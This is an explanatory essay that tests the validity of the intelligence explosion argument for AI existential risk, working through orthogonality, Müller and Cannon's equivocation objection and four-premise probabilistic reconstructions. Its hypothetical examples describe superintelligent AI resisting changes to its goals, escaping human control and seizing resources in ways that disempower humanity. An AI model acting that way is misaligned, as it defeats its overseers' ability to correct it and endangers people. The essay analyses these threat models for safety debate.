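# Is the intelligence explosion argument for existential risk from AI valid, and which premises does it need?

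## What is the intelligence explosion argument for existential risk?

The intelligence explosion argument is one argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently take away its control of the future. According to the argument, AI systems may come to help design better AI systems, which would help design even better ones. This accelerating improvement, called an intelligence explosion, would produce machines far more capable than any person, and people could not control them. A machine can be very intelligent and still have goals that leave no room for human beings, so on this view AI is an existential risk.

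"Existential risk" here means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but never regain a say in what happens to them. The broader term "catastrophic risk" covers the risk of any very large and lasting damage, including damage that humanity would survive.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes the argument as a kind of cornerstone for AI alignment, the field that tries to give advanced AI goals in keeping with human flourishing. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) raise an unusual objection to it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept both premises, each on a charitable reading, but deny that the conclusion follows from them.

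### Origins

The worry that machines might take control is older than the intelligence explosion argument. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) predicted that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He said that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing was less definite about control in another remark from the same year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that the species would still feel greatly humbled.

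The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

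People who quote the passage often drop the condition that the machine be docile, as a writer for Gizmodo observes. They also tend to drop the opening sentence of the paper, where Good says that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so the paper was hardly a plain warning. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge repeats in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Good's reasoning about design concerns how capable machines could become. Whether that would be good or bad for people depends on whether the machines are docile, and Good gives no reason in the passage to expect docility or to doubt it. In a lecture six years earlier, Good had named both Utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes, and had said that the important thing would be to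 give the machines the aim of serving people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, focused on what such a machine would aim at in a chapter for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) warned against assuming that every mind is like a human one. Old science-fiction magazines showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, as though an insect would share the tastes of a human male. Yudkowsky granted that advanced aliens might be able to re-engineer themselves to like soft skin, but argued that a creature that likes exoskeletons would not want to change its tastes. He held that human minds are a tiny fraction of all possible minds, so nobody may assume that an AI's mind would be among them. The catastrophe he feared begins when researchers build a system that works, without deeply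 understanding why, and wrongly believe that it will be friendly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas the names used in the later debate. They depend on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. For someone who saves money to see Japan, seeing Japan is the final goal and saving is an instrumental one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans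 than on the gorillas themselves.

### The argument in two premises

Bostrom's book develops the case over many chapters. Müller and Cannon condense it into three lines:

- **Singularity claim:** There is a realistic prospect of superintelligent AI, and such an AI would be out of human control.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** An agent of any level of intelligence can have any goal.
- **Conclusion:** Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk to humanity.

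Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he wrote that the chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify because it was clever in only one narrow domain. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as one intellect, and in many fields they do worse than a single person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

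In the argument above, "singularity" refers only to the arrival of superintelligent AI, but the word has also been used more loosely. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Eden also notes that some later writers use it for a future in which people merge with their technology.

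The intelligence explosion is the usual reason for believing the singularity claim, though it appears in neither premise. If AI that roughly matches human beings can improve itself or build its successors, then superintelligence seems a realistic prospect, and it might arrive too fast for people to control. A reader could reject the explosion and accept the singularity claim on other grounds. The claim also has two parts, one about what AI will be able to do and one about whether people could restrain it, and evidence for the first is not necessarily evidence for the second.

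Häggström, who defends the argument, thinks the two-premise version captures an important aspect of how many researchers in the field reason, but it leaves out parts of Bostrom's case. Betz's (2017) diagram of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, puts orthogonality next to two further supports, instrumental convergence and the claim that even an early superintelligence would have the means to bring all the resources on Earth under its control. The diagram also has a stronger conclusion, that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The two-premise version is best read as a summary that is short enough to test.

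### Orthogonality and the paperclip maximiser

"Orthogonal" is a word from geometry for lines at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on the horizontal axis and final goals on the vertical axis, each point represents a combination of a level of intelligence and a goal. If the orthogonality thesis is true, an agent is possible at more or less every point, and greater intelligence does not by itself change an agent's goal. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess computers, which differ enormously in strength but all have the same goal. They add that the graph is a metaphor, since it is doubtful that either goals or intelligence vary along a single dimension.

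The words "more or less" in Bostrom's version allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently desires to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these exceptions as minor. More importantly, he limits the thesis to which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

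The best-known example of such a combination is the paperclip maximiser, from Bostrom's 2003 paper. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and the machine ends up with making paperclips as its top goal. It resists every attempt to change that goal, and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine doesn't have to be stupid or hate anyone to do this. Making paperclips is its final goal, while metal, energy and freedom from interference are instrumental goals, and humans are in the way. Eden reports that nearly all serious writers on the subject see the danger in this kind of indifference and dismiss the robot uprising seen in films.

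The paperclip example is deliberately silly. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom added an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi. He suggested that machines with such simple goals would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This engineering claim goes beyond orthogonality and needs its own evidence.

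The argument needs the orthogonality thesis or an equivalent premise. Without one, an optimist could reply that great intelligence always brings goodness, so a superintelligence could be entirely out of human control and still be no threat. Some people accept the singularity claim and look forward to the result; Müller and Cannon cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an example. They also note that even a perfectly ethical machine might end the human species if that were the most ethical course, though "risk" would then probably be the wrong word.

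The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good values. Bostrom therefore writes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolent concern for others. In a 2003 paper, he granted that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, but held that its designers would still have to decide its original motivations.

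### Valid arguments and sound ones

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, "All fish can fly; a trout is a fish; so a trout can fly" is valid, but it is not sound because the first premise is false. Validity depends on how the statements connect, so we can check it without knowing whether the premises are true.

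One way for an argument to look valid without being so is equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, so that premises which seem to connect do not. Take this example:

- Doctors may prescribe antibiotics.
- Anna, who has a doctorate in medieval history, is a doctor.
- So Anna may prescribe antibiotics.

Each premise is true if "doctor" is read in its natural sense there. But the word means a physician in one premise and the holder of a doctorate in the other, so nothing follows about Anna. Using a single sense throughout doesn't rescue the argument, because it makes one premise false. If "doctor" means physician, Anna is not a doctor, and if it means anyone with a doctorate, not every doctor is allowed to prescribe antibiotics. Müller and Cannon claim that the argument for existential risk has the same flaw, with "intelligence" as the ambiguous word.

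A valid statement of the argument lists all its assumptions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which of them is false. This is useful even to readers who already think AI is dangerous and may not need the argument to be valid. An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, and Müller and Cannon allow that highly capable AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

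An exchange from 2016 shows why it matters how the argument's premises are listed. Yudkowsky set out the case for worrying about unfriendly AI as a series of statements and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. The item on orthogonality combined several claims, including that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the other claims too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that they all meant roughly the same thing. But the claims are different, because someone could accept moral internalism and still have no reason to expect AI to be nice, if they also thought engineers could build a powerful AI that never makes a moral judgement. Because the claims were bundled together,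 neither side could tell whether they disagreed or about which claim.

The list of premises also helps people who accept the conclusion decide what to do. If the danger depends mainly on the goals a machine acquires in training, improving training is the way to reduce it. If it depends on control, restricting what AI systems can access and building reliable ways to shut them down may help more. If it depends entirely on an intelligence explosion, measurements of how fast AI is improving AI should change opinion a great deal, in either direction.

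Would the conclusion follow from the two premises if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout the argument, and does it mean the same thing throughout? If a superintelligence could question its own goals, could it still keep bad ones? If there are moral truths, would they lead it to give those goals up? A goal can be possible without any machine ever having it, so it also matters which goals a superintelligence would probably have, and whether most of them would lead it to harm humanity. Finally, what would have to be true of AI progress for an explosion to happen, and does the danger require an explosion or only a loss of human control?

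## Does the conclusion follow from the two premises as usually stated?

Müller and Cannon object that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. Suppose they are wrong about that, and the word has one meaning throughout. The conclusion still does not follow, because the premises are about different sets of machines. This is easier to see if each line states whether it concerns every AI, at least one AI, or AIs that are merely possible:

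- **Singularity claim, first part:** There is a realistic prospect that somebody will build at least one superintelligent AI.
- **Singularity claim, second part:** Every superintelligent AI that anybody builds would be out of human control.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** For more or less every level of intelligence and every final goal, an agent with both is possible in principle.
- **Conclusion:** There is a realistic prospect that a superintelligent AI will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

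Both parts of the singularity claim are about machines that people may actually build, while the orthogonality thesis is about machines that could exist in principle. Bostrom calls these "logically possible" agents, which means only that their description does not contradict itself. Even a bridge of solid gold across the Atlantic is logically possible. No premise connects the machines that could exist in principle with the ones that people will build.

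### A world where both premises hold and nobody is in danger

Describing one situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false is enough to show that an argument is invalid. Logicians call such a situation a countermodel.

Both premises could be true in a world where humanity is safe. In that world, every mix of intelligence and goals is possible in principle, so a paperclip maximiser could exist. Engineers are about to build superintelligent machines that nobody will be able to restrain. But everyone uses the same training method, which gives every AI benign goals, so the machines' goals would never lead them to overrule people, although they could.

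The method must be reliable because the conclusion is about risk. If the engineers had merely been lucky, the machines would still have posed an existential risk, just as a person who survives Russian roulette still took a risk. With a reliable method, the chance of bad goals is negligible, although they remain possible in principle. A possible event can even have a probability of exactly zero. For example, a perfectly sharp dart must land somewhere on the board, but its chance of landing on any exact point is zero.

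A countermodel does not have to be likely, but some ways of arriving at such a world are not far-fetched. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several without assessing how likely they are. Benign goals might turn out to be about as easy to build as any others, and since nearly all developers want them, most AIs would have them. Alien minds might be so hard to create from scratch that developers copy human brains instead, including their motives. Bostrom himself allowed for the first kind of case when he wrote that if the designers of a superintelligence can successfully engineer its goals, we can predict that it will pursue the goals they chose.

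For comparison, almost any mixture of chemicals can go into a tablet, and patients swallow tablets they can't check. It doesn't follow that prescriptions are dangerous. To find out whether they are, we would have to know how pharmacists fill them.

The second gap is between bad goals and catastrophe. An uncontrollable superintelligence might care only about computing one very long sum. It could finish the sum in a week, in a single data centre, and then stop, having done no harm even though it gave no weight to human survival. Neither of the two premises rules out cases like this, so the argument needs another premise about what machines with such goals would do.

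In an online discussion of the paper, Müller offered a more formal version of the argument. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI is an existential risk. There is such a prospect, so AI is an existential risk. This version has the valid form "if A, then B; A; so B", but whether its premises are true depends on what "can have any goals" means. If it means that any goals are possible in principle, the "if" premise is false, as the world with the reliable training method shows. If it means that there is a real chance of almost any goals, the "if" premise is far more plausible, but the other premise then goes beyond the orthogonality thesis and needs evidence about how people build AI. Müller's own doubt was whether a single sense of "intelligence" could fit both halves of the description.

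### How much orthogonality does the argument need?

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of at least three strengths:

- **Existence claim:** At least one possible superintelligence has bad goals.
- **Pairing claim:** In principle, more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence. This is Bostrom's thesis.
- **Independence claim:** An agent's level of intelligence tells us nothing about which goals it is likely to have.

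The existence claim is enough to refute the objection that every possible superintelligence would be too smart to be bad, since that takes only one possible exception. A summary of Bostrom's argument republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) states the thesis in roughly this form, as the claim that there is "no necessary connection between high intelligence and benevolence". But neither the existence claim nor the pairing claim refutes the weaker objection that a superintelligence would *probably* be too smart to be bad.

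The pairing claim supports specific examples, such as the paperclip maximiser. It also gives reason for hope, because if more or less any goal can go with great intelligence, then so can concern for human welfare. Bostrom wrote that people might be able to build a machine with that concern by deliberate effort. The existence claim gives no such reason for hope, since it would be true even if every possible superintelligence were bad. The pairing claim is therefore more useful to researchers who try to give AI good goals than to people who only want to warn about bad ones.

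Bostrom's orthogonality thesis says that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with "more or less any" final goal, which allows some exceptions. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that Bostrom called the constraints on these combinations "weak" in his 2012 paper but dropped the word in his 2014 book. The essay argues that the constraints, such as limited memory and goals that undermine themselves, rule out innumerable goals, and that these exceptions defeat the thesis if it is taken literally. That may be right about the wording, but the exceptions would reduce the danger only if they ruled out the harmful goals. Making paperclips, for example, is neither too complicated for a superintelligence to remember nor obviously self-undermining.

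Under the independence claim, learning how intelligent an agent is should not change our estimate of what it probably wants at all. In symbols, P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal). People rely on something like this when they argue that a superintelligence would almost certainly have unfriendly goals because human-friendly goals are a tiny part of all possible goals. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* attributes this reading to Robert Miles, known for videos about AI safety, who asked why anyone should expect to hit such a small target in such a large space without a specific reason.

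Even if intelligence and goals are independent, the small-target argument needs a further assumption, that the process by which people build AI picks goals more or less at random. Intelligence could be unrelated to goals while most AIs had the goals their makers wanted. Similarly, a car's colour may be unrelated to its top speed, but most cars are still white, black or grey, because manufacturers choose the colours that people buy.

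The case for existential risk does not require intelligence and goals to be independent either. Suppose that bad goals became rarer as AI grew more intelligent, so that half of moderately intelligent systems had them but only a fifth of superintelligent ones. The independence claim would then be false, but a one-in-five chance of bad goals in an uncontrollable superintelligence would still be alarming.

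*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. But even if the two are connected, the connection could be too weak to make bad goals rare. To defeat the argument for risk, a critic has to show that this connection, or something else, makes bad goals unlikely.

Defenders have encouraged the confusion by how they word the thesis. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom says the thesis implies "the independence of intelligence and final goals", although he argues only for a claim about possibility. In his diagram of the 2014 book, Betz words the thesis as two claims: that cognitive abilities are "largely independent" of final goals, and that they do not determine those goals. As the forum essay points out, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong first set out to show that highly intelligent agents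 can exist with more or less any goals. He then rephrased this as the claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals, which is easy to read as a claim about likelihood.

The essay reports two polls on how readers understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 people chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In the second, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and an early comment on the second poll may have swayed later answers. The polls suggest little more than that both readings are in use.

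According to the essay, advocates of AI safety defend the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then rely on the claim that it is likely. This criticism is fair when someone offers orthogonality as the whole case about goals. The argument needs a substantial probability of bad goals, and the existence and pairing claims are too weak to establish that. The independence claim doesn't establish it either, and isn't needed to do so.

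### Would be, could be, or would probably be out of control

The second half of the singularity claim is similarly loose. Müller and Cannon write that superintelligent AI "would be" out of human control. A reader of their paper took this to mean that it definitely would be, and remarked that few people who worry about AI believe anything so strong. The reader suggested that nearly all of them think it could be out of control, and that a more pessimistic group thinks the probability is unacceptably high. Müller replied that he and Cannon had meant "definitely", but that perhaps the argument does not require this and so has a different form.

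The argument does not require that a superintelligent AI would definitely be out of human control. That premise would be false if people managed to restrain a single superintelligence, even if ten others escaped. Müller and Cannon's supporting reason is also more modest than their premise. They write that it is hard to control entities more intelligent than oneself, but people sometimes succeed at hard things. Saying only that such an AI "could be" out of control is too weak. A nuclear power station could get out of control, but that alone isn't enough to decide whether to build one. The useful reading is that such an AI would be out of human control with substantial probability.

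"Risk" also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, which is the ordinary one, there is a risk of something if it has any chance of happening. The two premises then come close to establishing the conclusion. If all we know about a superintelligence's goals is that they could be anything, we can hardly rule out goals that would lead it to destroy us. Müller and Cannon seem to reason this way when they reconstruct the argument. They write that because the AI may have more or less any goal and is out of control, "there is a risk" of conflict with humans.

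But the weak reading proves too little to guide decisions. An event that would kill eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths if its probability is one in a hundred, and less than one death if its probability is one in a trillion. Müller and Cannon observe that a catastrophe on this scale deserves discussion even if its probability is very small. That is reasonable, but "very small" could mean roughly either of these probabilities, and they call for quite different amounts of effort.

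Bostrom's conclusion is much stronger than the claim that an existential catastrophe is possible. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a paper on the goals that AIs might share, quotes him as saying that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence, which means it will happen unless somebody prevents it. Premises about what is merely possible can't support that conclusion, so an argument for a substantial risk must include probabilities in its premises.

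### A valid version with four premises

The following version closes both gaps:

- **Capability premise:** AI able to overpower humanity is a realistic prospect.
- **Control premise:** Such an AI would, with substantial probability, be out of human control.
- **Goal premise:** Such an AI would, with substantial probability, have final goals that give human survival and freedom too little weight.
- **Harm premise:** An uncontrolled AI with such goals would probably destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.
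- **Conclusion:** AI is therefore an existential risk, with a probability at least as high as the four premises together imply.

Each premise has to be about the same machine. If one AI escaped control but had good goals, while another had bad goals but stayed under control, nothing would follow about catastrophe. So the premises form a chain, and each asks for a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. Let C be the event that somebody builds an AI able to overpower humanity, U that at least one such AI is uncontrolled, G that at least one of the uncontrolled AIs has goals of the dangerous kind, and H that at least one of those destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Then:

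P(C and U and G and H) = P(C) × P(U | C) × P(G | C and U) × P(H | C and U and G)

This is the chain rule, a theorem of probability that holds whether or not the events depend on one another. It makes the argument valid in the sense that anyone who accepts a figure for each factor must accept the product.

Take 0.5 for capability, 0.4 for control, 0.4 for goals and 0.5 for harm. These figures are purely illustrative and are nobody's estimate. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04, or one chance in 25. The same figures also give the probability of every way in which the chain could break:

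| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds an AI able to overpower humanity | 1 − 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Somebody does, but people keep control | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| People lose control, but the AI's goals are acceptable | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| An uncontrolled AI has dangerous goals, but humanity keeps its future | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.04 |
| An uncontrolled AI with dangerous goals destroys or disempowers humanity | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.04 |

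*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) presents an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. This argument is also valid, so humanity survives only if at least one premise is false. The four-premise version splits the second premise into separate questions about control, goals and harm, each with its own evidence.

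A person can consistently think that every premise is likely and that catastrophe is not. If each of four steps has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all four happen is only about 0.41. Anyone who puts the product of the probabilities above one half must put each of them above one half. A sceptic has an easier task, because one very small probability is enough to make the product small. If the chance of dangerous goals in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.4, the product would fall from 0.04 to 0.001.

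The product is a lower bound on the total existential risk from AI because it covers only one route to catastrophe. People might also use a fully controlled AI to do something irreversible, or an uncontrolled AI with decent goals might make a terrible mistake. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones and does not confine AI risk to superintelligence. If all the other routes added one percentage point in the example, the total would be 0.05. However, someone who overestimates the four factors will get a lower bound that is too high.

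None of the four premises uses the word "intelligence" or states the orthogonality thesis. The goal premise would be false if every AI capable of overpowering humanity had to be benevolent. The orthogonality thesis, if true, now supports the goal premise by ruling out that possibility, but it doesn't establish how likely dangerous goals are.

### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Yudkowsky has warned against this kind of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He gives the example of Nate Silver, a statistician who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% probability and arrived at about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's method would then have given Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction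 markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky found three mistakes that tend to occur together when people estimate an event's probability by dividing it into stages. They forget that the probability of a later stage should assume the earlier ones have happened, or they remember this but fail to imagine how much that surprise would have taught them. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so using enough stages can make any event look improbable. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to an optimistic blogger, applies the warning to a five-stage argument about AI. Multiplying five stages at 90% each gives 59%, and five at 80% each gives about a third.

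Yudkowsky's second example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for future revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his figures did assume the earlier stages had succeeded, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. Later in the discussion, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

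Kaufman has the stronger argument about the method. The chain rule gives the right answer if the figures are right, and a forecaster who refuses to divide up a question can also go wrong, by overlooking how many things have to happen. But Yudkowsky's warnings about the figures are worth applying to the four premises. His first warning is the most serious. If developers had already lost control of a very powerful AI, that would be evidence that they had been hasty or did not understand their system, and either fault would also make bad goals more likely. An AI with good goals might also let people correct it, in which case the AIs that escaped control would be more likely than average to have bad goals. If these considerations raised the goal factor from 0.4 to 0.7, the product would rise from 0.04 to 0.07.

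Overlooked routes are less of a problem for a figure that is presented as a lower bound. The example above does show the habit of choosing middling figures, since all of its figures lie between 0.4 and 0.5. It illustrates how the premises combine and should not influence anyone's estimate of the danger.

### How other reconstructions handle the gaps

The summary republished by the IEET, like Betz's diagram, includes instrumental convergence alongside orthogonality. In the summary's version, a superintelligence would have reason to seek unlimited resources whatever its final goals. This thesis covers much of what the harm premise asserts, but it would make the goal premise unnecessary only if every goal led to the same dangerous behaviour. If even a few goals are safe, the argument still needs a premise about which goals are likely, because developers may be aiming at exactly the safe ones.

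Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, breaks Bostrom's case into more propositions. In this version, a machine will try to increase its own intelligence as a means to its other goals. Machines are easier to improve than human minds, so its intelligence will grow explosively, which is likely to give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. It will then determine the fate of the world. Benthall's list replaces orthogonality with Proposition 6, that a machine's goals are unlikely to be "aligned with the values of humans". Because this proposition is about likelihood, it fills the gap that the countermodel exposed. However, orthogonality cannot establish it, and Benthall sets it aside to concentrate on the explosion.

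His list still has no separate harm premise, and it needs one because "aligned" is too vague. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an AI that values people's drinking green tea slightly more than it should. Its goals are, strictly speaking, misaligned, but nobody would expect it to end civilisation. Thorstad suggests that a serious argument needs a much stronger notion of misalignment, such as giving far too little weight to the badness of disempowering people. The goal premise is worded with that in mind.

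Thorstad examines a six-premise argument by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, but Thorstad states them unconditionally. The unconditional form suits a debate about which premise is false, but multiplying the premises' probabilities requires the conditional form. When events depend on one another, the probability that they all happen is not the product of their separate probabilities.

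Thorstad's main objection is to the step from goals to harm. He separates three claims that other writers run together. The first is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. The third is that they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. None of these claims implies the next. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that this does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The harm premise requires the third claim, at least for AIs with goals of the dangerous kind, so an argument that establishes only the first leaves the premise unsupported.

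## Do the two premises mean the same thing by "intelligence"?

The two-premise argument has gaps even if "intelligence" means the same thing in both premises, but Müller and Cannon argue that it doesn't. They think the singularity claim is true if intelligence is the full range of human cognitive abilities, and the orthogonality thesis is true if intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a given end. An argument that switches between these senses would fail for the same reason as the argument that a medieval historian can prescribe antibiotics.

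### The quotations behind the charge

The evidence that the premises use "intelligence" in two senses comes from definitions. Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing a machine with human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon infer that the singularity claim is about an agent like us but more intelligent, and they call its ability general intelligence. Since people can reflect on their goals, Müller and Cannon expect an agent with general intelligence to be able to do so too.

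For the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon quote the 2012 paper in which Bostrom took intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". Bostrom added that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Müller and Cannon call this capacity instrumental intelligence and find it in other well-known definitions. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, measures an entity's intelligence by how likely its actions are to bring about what it wants, given what it has perceived.

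These definitions fit classical decision theory, in which an agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. A Go player for whom a win is worth 1 and a loss 0 would choose the move most likely to win. The theory covers how an agent should act on its utilities, but hardly addresses when it should change them. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who found it puzzling that the literature had neglected even the possibility of changing them.

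### The indexed argument and the dilemma

Müller and Cannon mark the two senses with the letters g and i. With the letters spelled out, the argument becomes:

- **Singularity claim:** AI with *general* superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goals.
- **Conclusion:** AI with *general and instrumental* superintelligence is an existential risk to humanity.

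They think both premises are true when read this way, but the conclusion no longer follows. To repair the argument, a defender has to use the same sense in both premises, and Müller and Cannon see trouble either way:

| Sense used throughout | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful, because the AI could reflect on its goals and revise them |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because the AI may be too limited to be dangerous | Plausible |

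In their abstract, they write that at least one premise would then be false. In their table they are more cautious and put a question mark after both doubtful combinations. A defender needs only one row to work. The rest of this section is about the instrumental row, because the general row depends on whether an AI able to question its goals could still keep bad ones.

The charge depends on reading more into Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than is there. He calls the definition "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented". A machine would qualify if it greatly outperformed people at virtually every intellectual task, however it worked inside and whether or not it resembled us in other ways.

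### Why a part can't stand in for the whole

An obvious reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence would then have plenty of instrumental intelligence, so the orthogonality thesis would seem to apply to it. Müller and Cannon find the first claim plausible, but answer that the thesis would still hold only for the instrumental part of the agent's intelligence.

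They are right that inclusion is not enough. Let I be a high level of instrumental intelligence, R the remaining abilities that make up general intelligence, and G some goal. The orthogonality thesis implies that an agent with I and G is possible. But the argument needs an agent with I, R and G to be possible, and R might stop the agent from keeping G. Similarly, for every size and every liquid, there could be a bucket of that size that holds that liquid. It doesn't follow that the bucket could also be made of iron, because strong acid eats through iron.

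But iron buckets can hold water and paint. Anyone who thinks that R rules out G needs a reason specific to R and G, as a chemist has for iron and acid. Müller and Cannon's reason is that R includes reflection on goals. A defender can dispute that reason or argue that I is dangerous enough without R. Bostrom allowed for the second reply in 2012, when he wrote that an agent might have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack some faculty that full rationality or a full grasp of morality requires, and that such systems could still be very powerful.

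### Why isn't AlphaGo dangerous?

Müller and Cannon test this possibility with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs from the company DeepMind that play Go better than any human. These programs are purely instrumental and, at Go, superintelligent, yet they pose no existential risk. Müller and Cannon ask whether the programs would need more instrumental intelligence to pose one, or whether their intelligence is too specific to one domain. If it is too specific, how would an instrumental system begin to consider other environments? A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like.

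Legg and Hutter's definition covers the first part of this question, because they turned the phrase "a wide range of environments" into a formula. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

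Suppose there are only three environments: two simple puzzles, described in 2 and 3 bits, and chess, described in 10. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. A program that plays perfect chess but gets no reward in the puzzles scores about 0.001. A crude learner that gets half the reward in each puzzle and none at chess scores about 0.19, nearly 200 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, 90% of the time takes the action that looks best, and otherwise acts at random. They add that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

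By this measure, AlphaGo has very little instrumental intelligence. Breadth was part of the idea from the start. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper on the same measure, states that intelligence is not the ability to deal with "one fixed and known environment". Stuart Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis, *General purpose intelligence*, likewise concerns agents that achieve their goals effectively "in general situations". A system can be both instrumental and broad, although Müller and Cannon's label "instrumental" can suggest a narrow tool.

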